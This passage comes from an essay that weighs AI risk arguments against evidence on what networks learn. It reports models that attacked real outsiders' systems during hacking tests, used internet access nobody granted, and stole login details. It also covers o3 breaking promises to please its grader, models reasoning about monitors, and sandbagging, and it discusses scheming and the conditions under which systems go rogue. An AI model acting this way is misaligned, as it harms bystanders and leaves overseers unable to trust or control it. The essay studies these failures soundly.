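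The behaviour seen in the incident recurred in simulations. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate for six other models was 8% or less. Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Claude models attacked rarely or never, but they suspected that someone was testing their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of samples.

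On the whole, the incident supports Carlsmith. Finishing the task is one of the aims he listed, and people also find excuses for doing what is convenient. The incident fits the persona account less well. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, but Järviniemi and colleagues describe no such traits, only a model that kept trying to get the flag. We would not normally say that a person who entered a hacking contest and attacked a bystander's project had done the task well, because staying within the rules is part of the task. The concept steering Mythos 5 may have been cruder than doing the task well, such as getting the flag by any available route.

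The incident also shows that a model can have the right concept without acting on it. Mythos 5 could recognise harm to a real person and applied the concept correctly when asked, but the concept did not control what it did in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise better to direct questions than to difficult, multi-step tasks. If so, researchers who test a model's values by asking about them will tend to get reassuring answers.

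The evidence for all of this can't rule out stranger aims. Researchers inferred the model's motive from its actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and the last two rely on what the model itself says. After four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic first reported that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had said.

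The strongest evidence against a hidden aim in those four incidents is Anthropic's finding that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises, except when they tried to end the task, and made no attempt to hide what they had done. They worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, with internet access that nobody had intended them to have. Mythos 5 obtained login details from a computer that had installed its malicious software, and used them to get into a security company's database. A model with some further goal could have used that access to pursue it. However, a strange goal that happened to be best served by finishing the exercise would have led to the same behaviour.

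## Whether reward training and strong optimisation pull systems away from human concepts

Most comparisons between networks and people use ordinary pictures, sentences or questions. A network that agrees with people on these may still disagree with them on cases found by optimisation, which here means any search for whatever scores best on some measure. For example, an attacker can search for a small change to an image that fools a classifier, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. If a network's concept differs from the human one only in rare cases, such a search can find those cases even if ordinary testing never would.

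### Adversarial images

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a picture that people see as an apple with some faint noise on it, but that a classifier confidently labels "toaster". To make a picture like this, an attacker takes an ordinary image, *x*, with the correct label *y*, and looks for the change, δ, that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{Loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

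Here *f* is the classifier, and ε limits how much any number in the image can change. A common limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker can calculate gradients as training does, but uses them to change the pixels and raise the loss.

Tiny changes can add up because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier calculates its "toaster" score by multiplying each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing one number by 8/255 changes the score by only 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 by that amount, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by almost 1. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness.

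Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that the weakness comes from how people teach networks to see. A person sees a cat from many distances and angles, with eyes that are always moving, while a classifier learns to match still images with labels. They therefore gave their network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with added noise and jitter. They also found that when an attack made a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers still mostly represented a dog, so they combined predictions from different layers, using a rule meant to stop any one layer from dominating. With no training on attacked images, a combination of three such networks correctly classified about 72% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and about 48% on a similar set with 100 categories. A little training on attacked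 images raised these figures to about 78% and 51%.

The network also seemed to fail in more human ways. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and reused the cloud's white as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it coloured the elephant green and added spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes this as evidence that networks can learn human-like visual concepts from internet images if their design makes them consistent across scales.

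That evidence is now much weaker. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the random noise and the voting rule had mostly hidden the network's weaknesses from the standard attack. They made the loss so jagged that the attack got stuck. The researchers replaced the voting rule with a simple average, found images that fooled this easier target, and tried them on the original. With some further improvements, this reduced accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on the harder set. (The starting figure of 62% is below 72% because they tested a single network trained with the public code.)

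Only some of the successful attacks made changes that people could interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust networks often have interpretable weaknesses, but that having such weaknesses doesn't show a network is robust. The multi-resolution design may have brought the network's concepts somewhat closer to human ones, but a better search found cases where they still differ.

According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, searching for the image that a classifier scores as most apple-like leads away from what people call an apple. A system whose goal used the classifier's concept of an apple, and which could choose what to produce, might therefore produce things people wouldn't call apples, even if no one was trying to fool it.

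### Over-optimising a learned reward

Something similar happens when developers tune a language model against a reward model. Measuring this effect with human raters would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

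One method they used was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method, the true quality followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

*R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

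| Answers to choose from | Distance from the original model | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives no improvement at all. The formula for reinforcement learning has log *d* in place of the second *d*, and true quality again rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

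Random errors in the reward model are not enough to explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Answers that score 4 would then have an average true quality of 2, and answers that score 8 would have an average of 4. High scores would overstate quality, but higher-scoring answers would still be better on average. For quality to fall as scores rise, the errors must follow a different pattern, for example by being largest among the highest-scoring answers. Systematic errors, such as a tendency to overrate long or flattering answers, could have that effect.

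*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, so at least part of the problem involved crude proxies rather than alien ones.

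More recent work connects the problem to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement for a simplified case:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*K* is how far the model may move from its starting point (the square of *d* above), and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm grows slowly, so if *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%.

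The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, so it leaves out the main advantage of having a concept, that it applies to new cases. But the researchers also tested reward models built from pretrained language models, which can generalise, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. The best achievable quality still grew very slowly with the number of comparisons. A formula using the square root of the logarithm of that number accounted for 95–99% of the variation, but one using the plain logarithm did almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

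In both sets of experiments, "true quality" means the rating given by a larger network, which probably makes systematic errors of its own. The results show that a learned concept of a good answer can match its source on typical answers and diverge from it on extreme ones, but they don't show what goals the tuned model acquires.

### Agents that start from nothing

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The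 agent that kept collecting keys comes from the same paper.

The agent might have been aiming for the wall beside the coin instead of just running right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The network also had a second part, which estimated future reward and helped to train the part that chose the actions. This second part gave the highest value to positions next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to its estimates. So the two parts had learned different proxies for reaching the coin, one being to move right and the other to be next to the wall.

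"Run right" is a crude goal but not an alien one. It was also easy to correct, since placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin after exploring levels with moved coins, without receiving any information about reward in those levels.

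*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these experiments, suggests that simplicity bias explains the failure, because reaching the end of the level is a simpler goal than one that also involves the coin. But the post also describes an agent rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. The agent first chopped every tree it could and later learned to leave about six. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple the final goal is.

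Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model knows what coins are before reinforcement learning begins. Developers can tell it to collect the coin, and training may then only need to connect the goal to a concept it already has. A current model would therefore be unlikely to make the CoinRun agent's mistake. But pretraining also teaches a model about exams, examiners and ways of pleasing them, so it could aim for the approval of whoever is scoring it. The CoinRun agent could not have done this because it had no concept of such approval.

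### Learning to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Ordinary tests seldom show this, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intended. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during reinforcement learning for general abilities, before any safety training.

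So they changed the model's beliefs by training one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
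|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that conflicted with what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. Across 14 sets of coding tests using harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence also grew on average during training. The relative influence of users and OpenAI's leaders stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone. In a separate comparison, the grader's preferences had an average effect of 86 percentage points on an open OpenAI model trained to cheat on tests, up from 33 in the original model.

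The size of the trend varied between tests. The early version's results are also a little hard to interpret, since both sets of documents made it keep its promise far more often, perhaps just because they mentioned honesty so much. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else. Still, changing a model's belief and watching its behaviour change is better evidence about what steers it than asking it or reading its reasoning.

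In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have pulled the model away from the intended goal and towards another human concept, "what the grader wants". Students who study only what will be on the exam have much the same aim. But this is an odd concept to have in a goal, because its content changes with the grader. The model's behaviour would be hard to predict when there was no grader, or when the model was wrong about what the grader rewarded.

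More examples from ordinary training tasks may not help either. They helped in CoinRun because an agent that always ran to the right lost reward whenever the coin was somewhere else. A model that correctly predicts how its grader will score it never loses reward this way, however varied the tasks are.

### Changes in written reasoning

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, describes related changes in the reasoning that o3 wrote before answering. As reinforcement learning went on, the model wrote more about how its work might be scored or monitored. In alignment tests of a kind it hadn't trained on, the share of samples in which it mentioned that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The trend also appeared where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. OpenAI has since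 listed other models whose training versions reasoned about graders unprompted, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6.

The model began to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever was overseeing or scoring it from outside the scenario in the prompt. Researchers noticed this only after reading a lot of the model's reasoning by hand. A monitor that looked for words like "grader" could have missed it. The concept behind these words was ordinary, though, and the researchers found no sign of the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment.

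Safety training afterwards had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model now had better motives or had just stopped writing about the bad ones. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, such reasoning also increased when OpenAI trained models further for ability after their safety training, though OpenAI had not studied this in depth.

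Researchers disagree about how much of this is normal. The released version of o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. One of the researchers who studied o3 argued, in the discussion of the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*, that word meanings drift by default when a model is rewarded only for results. On this view, other companies' models write readable English because their developers trained them to. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no such training, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and DeepSeek tuned the model's successor on readable examples.

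Other participants thought o3 was an exception. They pointed out that models from many companies write much more clearly, including some that are more capable and probably had more reinforcement learning. They also complained that the opposing theory was hard to refute, because its supporters could count any unreadable model as evidence and attribute the readable ones to training that outsiders couldn't see.

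Both sides had been discussing o3's repetitive strings together with its shifts in meaning, but new evidence suggests that the strings came almost entirely from later safety training, after the shifts in meaning had appeared. The researcher who studied o3 compared its reasoning before that training to private notes in a shorthand that had evolved over time, and didn't think it was much like a new alien language.

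The critics have a fair point about evidence. Settling the question would take an experiment that gave several copies of one pretrained model the same rewards but put only some of them under pressure to write clearly. Even a clear result would mostly be about the models' wording rather than their concepts. A model can call its grader a "scoreboard" and still have the usual concept of a grader, or write perfect English about honesty while attaching a different concept to the word.

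### Does more reinforcement learning mean less convergence?

Networks may become similar in pretraining because they all learn to predict much the same data. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model learns from its own attempts. If an early attempt is rewarded, the model will try that approach more often and may never discover the alternatives. Two runs with the same tasks could learn different approaches because of early luck. The use of reinforcement learning has also grown quickly. xAI said in 2025 that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4. Evidence that pretrained networks share human concepts might therefore become less and less useful for understanding finished systems.

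The argument is plausible, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's concepts change. The experiment that improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 parameters suggests that reinforcement learning can work largely by redirecting skills the model already has. Testing how far this holds would require comparing a model's concepts directly before and after heavy reinforcement learning. The comparison of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a start, and found them largely intact.

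Reinforcement learning can also make models converge. Almost every task has a scorer, so working out what it rewards is useful nearly everywhere. OpenAI describes such reasoning as "convergently useful". As training goes on, models from different companies could therefore become more alike without getting closer to what their developers intended.

### Concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program, learned by reinforcement learning, playing only against itself and using no human data. Even so, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. The CoinRun agent also learned from scratch, but it needed only one crude rule to win. A crude rule isn't enough to win at chess, and the pressure to play well seems to have led AlphaZero to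 many of the ideas that people had found over centuries.

AlphaZero also became much stronger than any human player, so it may have found ideas that people had missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for them without starting from a list of human concepts. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse sequence it had considered, and looked for a direction in its internal activity that separated the two:

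$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

*z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity at each step of the better and worse sequences, and *v* is the direction that represents the concept. Keeping the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries small keeps the concept simple. The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games described it better than the network's activity in human games. Under 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

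Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
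| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster would have moved a bishop straight to a particular square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king's defence, which made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Each part of the plan was familiar to good players, but the combination was new. In another puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural".

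The study had four players and no control group, so it is only a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for odd moves in general. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reported that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but chose another, perhaps out of habit. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept before any teaching, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

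The study does show that people can learn a concept that is unfamiliar to them. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that a weaker network couldn't learn. Chess is also a favourable case, because everybody understands AlphaZero's goal of winning the game and only its means were unfamiliar. Players can check an odd move by analysing what follows, but someone learning a model's unfamiliar concept of honesty would have no such way to tell whether it was better than the human one or a mistake.

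## What each view implies for risk arguments based on the orthogonality thesis

A crude or alien goal threatens everyone only if several other things are also true. The usual argument for existential risk from AI has four premises:

1. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, including one that is terrible for people. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Training is likely to give a system goals that differ from the intended ones.
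3. If a system optimises hard for a goal that is even slightly wrong, the resulting world will have almost no value to people.
4. A capable enough system will be able to take control and optimise that hard.

Carlsmith finds much the same argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives. He sees this argument as a new version of an older one, that an AI's goals have to be exactly right.

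Evidence about what networks learn bears mainly on the claim about training. A simple way to see how much it matters is to multiply probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{wrong goal}) \times P(\text{disastrous if pursued} \mid \text{wrong goal}) \times P(\text{able to pursue it} \mid \text{both})$$

With invented values of 80%, 70% and 50%, the result is 28%. If learning from human data cut the chance of a wrong goal from 80% to 20%, the result would fall to 7%. The orthogonality thesis, which isn't one of the factors, implies only that the chance of a wrong goal need not be zero, and no discovery about training could refute it. What training can teach could also affect how disastrous a wrong goal is, since a goal close to the intended one may do less harm than an arbitrary one.

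Some philosophers think learning constrains goals much more tightly. Dung discusses Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a system that became generally capable would normally acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies by distinguishing understanding morality from being moved by it. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips could reconsider that goal, but changing it would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

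People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that the human counterpart of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as the drive to breathe, which people don't revise. Dung's reply shows that a clever system with a bad goal is possible, but Railton's hypothesis is about which systems learning tends to produce, so it needs evidence from training. Emergent misalignment counts somewhat against the hypothesis, because a small amount of fine-tuning made models malicious while many of their answers stayed coherent.

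### Counting goals

People often expect training to produce bad goals because there are so many of them. Carlsmith used a version of this argument in his report on scheming, also called deceptive alignment. The argument is that a model that earns high reward honestly needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Schemers therefore outnumber honest models among the systems that score well, and we should expect training to produce a schemer unless something favours honest models.

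Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every problem has about 430 million digits. Almost all the assignments that get the 992 problems right are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the network did well on problems it hadn't seen.

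In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples, even though it passed close to these bad solutions in parameter space. Training evidently doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit the training data.

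Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how someone lists the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners on the edge.

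| What is chosen at random | Chance that the line is longer |
|---|---|
| Both ends of the line, on the edge of the circle | 1/3 |
| The line's distance from the centre | 1/2 |
| The line's midpoint, anywhere in the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the question favours one method. The answer depends on how the line was drawn. Similarly, the share of possible AI goals that are bad means little without a description of how training selects a goal.

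A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of possible goals, unless whoever defined the space had built in very specific information about people. The post's author replied by analogy that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the less the count resembles real training. That seems right, and the commenter's exception is important because pretraining on human text puts an enormous amount of specific information about people into a model before anyone tries to give it a goal.

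### What simplicity bias leaves of the argument

In comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the writer Zack M. Davis pointed out that counting possibilities works for a lottery, where every ticket has the same chance, but fails when some possibilities are much more likely than others. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess of about 60% is very likely to be close. Networks favour simple functions, so we learn little from counting the complicated ones that fit the data.

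Davis gave the example of the CoinRun agent, which improved greatly once the coin was moved in a few training levels. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them, presumably because seeking the coin was simpler.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Suppose a program has a slot for its goal, and it takes 50 bits to write "helpfulness" there. A description that leaves the slot blank is 50 bits shorter and matches 2⁵⁰ programs, one for each way of filling the slot. If the bits in the slot are random, the program is about a million billion times as likely to have some other goal as to have this one. A simplicity bias doesn't exclude those other goals, because "has a goal" is a simpler specification than "has the goal of helpfulness".

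The other goals also have to survive training. Davis had assumed that training would select the simplest goal compatible with the training problems. Byrnes answered that every goal is compatible with them if the system can scheme, since giving the right answers is then the best way to pursue any goal. Davis had considered rating the essay +9 for its point about generalisation, but lowered that to +1 after reading this reply.

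One weak point in Byrnes's argument is its assumption that the system can already scheme when training settles its goal. Davis thought real networks tend to learn functions that are quick to compute, which would count against deception, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Carlsmith likewise notes that working out when to defect could make a schemer's algorithm more complicated, even if its goal is simple. Byrnes accepted that deception takes more computation but thought this might make very little difference in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He also agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

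Another weak point in the argument is its assumption that a model has a separate slot for its goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build such a slot, along with an engine able to pursue any goal placed in it. The engine would have to store information that is useless for its current goal, and training usually gets better results by fitting the whole network to the task. Even if a pretrained model had a slot, the slot would be unlikely to contain random bits, because the model already has concepts and personas that could guide its behaviour.

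Another commenter argued that even when possible systems are weighted by simplicity, those that generalise badly have more total weight than those that generalise well. Davis asked why this argument didn't also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their tuning data. The claim could still be true of goals in particular, but supporting it requires evidence about goals, which the size of the space of possible systems doesn't provide.

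The simplest function isn't necessarily safe. Davis cites Yudkowsky's argument about raters' predictable errors as a reason the simplest generalisation may not be the one developers want. It would then be useful for developers to ask which simple goals fit the data, and there might be few enough to test. Belrose and Pope go too far when they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is this unlikely.

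### Recognisable goals and crude ones

If training favours human concepts, the wrong goals it produces should mostly be recognisable to people, but they could still be terrible, because human concepts include revenge, domination and cruelty. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked his audience how they would feel about a human as all-powerful dictator of the universe, and gave "Not great" as his own answer.

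Even decent people might want very different things if they had unlimited power. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it to prevent suffering. Many people also want good things chiefly for themselves and their families. An AI that faithfully copied this pattern would have a very human-like goal, but it would want good things chiefly for itself.

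Some crude goals are much less dangerous than others. Dung mentions video game agents that found a way to collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Such an agent has a pointless goal, but it can achieve that goal without bothering anyone. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would select something like cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. They see no reason for it to blackmail the managers, because blackmail isn't among the features that separated safe plans from risky ones in its data.

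The hospital would have a useless system, and patients could die, but the failure would be easy to notice and stop. That outcome depends on the classifier scoring plans by how they look. If it could accurately predict whether a lawsuit would follow, a plan to blackmail the patients might well score highly. A crude goal therefore becomes more dangerous when it refers to outcomes in the world and the system can work out how to bring them about.

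Whether the goal can ever be satisfied also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always help. Their argument is stronger if the AI has more preferences. If each preference had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 20 preferences would have about a 64% chance of having at least one such preference, and an AI with 50 would have about a 92% chance.

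Carlsmith accepts that one such drive would give the system some reason to seek power, but says its other motives could outweigh that reason. He adds that the argument doesn't apply to a system with a single odd goal, such as a distorted idea of reward. So Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on the system having many messy drives. A system with one crude goal could be safer or more dangerous, depending on the goal.

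### How exact does a goal have to be?

The claim that a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future is known as the fragility of value. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boring repetition might replay one perfect experience for ever. He also suggests that as someone altered an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

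Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two measures of value may match closely across familiar options but not at all across the far larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure could then be no better, on the right measure, than one picked at random. Over-optimised reward models are a milder, small-scale example.

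Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are all quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose people value ten things, and an AI divides a fixed stock of resources among them in shares *x*₁ to *x*₁₀. The value of the result could depend on the shares in either of these ways:

$$V_{\text{multiply}} = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10})^{1/10}, \qquad V_{\text{add}} = \sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \cdots + \sqrt{x_{10}}$$

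Equal shares are best in both cases. The table shows how much value remains when the AI optimises perfectly for a goal with one mistake in it.

| The AI's mistake | Value left if the things multiply | Value left if they add up |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores one of the ten | 0% | 95% |
| It gives one of the ten half its proper weight | 98% | 99% |

Leaving something out is catastrophic only if everything else is worthless without it, as happiness might be in a world with no conscious beings. Giving it somewhat too little weight does little harm, whether or not the other things depend on it. However, the model doesn't capture the main worry behind extremal Goodhart, because its AI can only divide resources among things already on the list. A superintelligence might find something that fits its concept of happiness and that nobody would have thought to exclude.

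Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the boredom example. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce such a near miss. He expects a system to get some parts of the goal roughly right on its training data, but to maximize them in a way that is far from what people hoped for.

The argument that value is fragile isn't specific to AI, so it also implies that two humans with slightly different values would each make a universe that is nearly worthless by the other's standards. Carlsmith draws out the absurd conclusion that people couldn't trust even their own future selves, whose values might change a little after reading a book. He thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser. If he is right, some small differences in values are tolerable, and an AI with goals close enough to a decent person's might be acceptable too. Otherwise, goals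 made of human concepts are not much safer than alien ones once a system optimises hard enough.

Carlsmith lists some goals that should survive small errors. A system that mainly wanted to prevent suffering could be wrong about many other things without causing suffering. Another such goal is caring at least a little about what others want. In the model where values add up, giving people 1% of all resources would still secure 10% of the maximum value they could have had. He is sympathetic to the worry that this kind of caring is itself a narrow target. AIs also differ from people much more than people differ from one another, so human disagreements may be a poor guide to how large an error is tolerable.

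### Refusing to go rogue

Carlsmith's main reply to the risk argument is that developers need a system that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, meaning that it doesn't resist shutdown, escape or seize power, rather than one they could safely let run the universe. Even a system with perfect values might well seize power if it could do so easily, because it could then do more good.

He describes four parts of a system's motives that affect whether it goes rogue. These are its ambition for power, its inhibition against rogue acts, its dislike of failure and its satisfaction with the best safe option. He doesn't combine them in a formula, but a simple one would have the system go rogue when

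$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* is how much the system wants the power, *F* is how bad failure would be for it, *I* is its inhibition and *S* is its satisfaction with the safe option. With invented values of 10 for *A*, 20 for *F*, 3 for *I* and 2 for *S*, the system goes rogue if it has a 90% chance of success but not if it has a 70% chance. If success is certain, the fear of failure makes no difference, and only an inhibition of at least 8 would stop it. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument assumes something close to certain success. At intermediate levels of capability, developers can still limit the system's options, so a weaker inhibition can be enough.

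An inhibition can work even if it relies on an odd concept. Carlsmith contrasts recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most cat-like image possible. A classifier with a slightly alien concept of a cat will probably recognise cats well, but the most cat-like image it can create may look nothing like a cat. Refusing to go rogue seems to him more like recognition, since the system has to notice that an action is forbidden and rule it out, not find the least rogue action imaginable. A system motivated by schmonesty could therefore be safe if schmonesty and honesty agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith says nobody has yet made an argument for the "fragility of corrigibility" (roughly, of being safe and open to correction without having perfect values) comparable to the one for the fragility of value.

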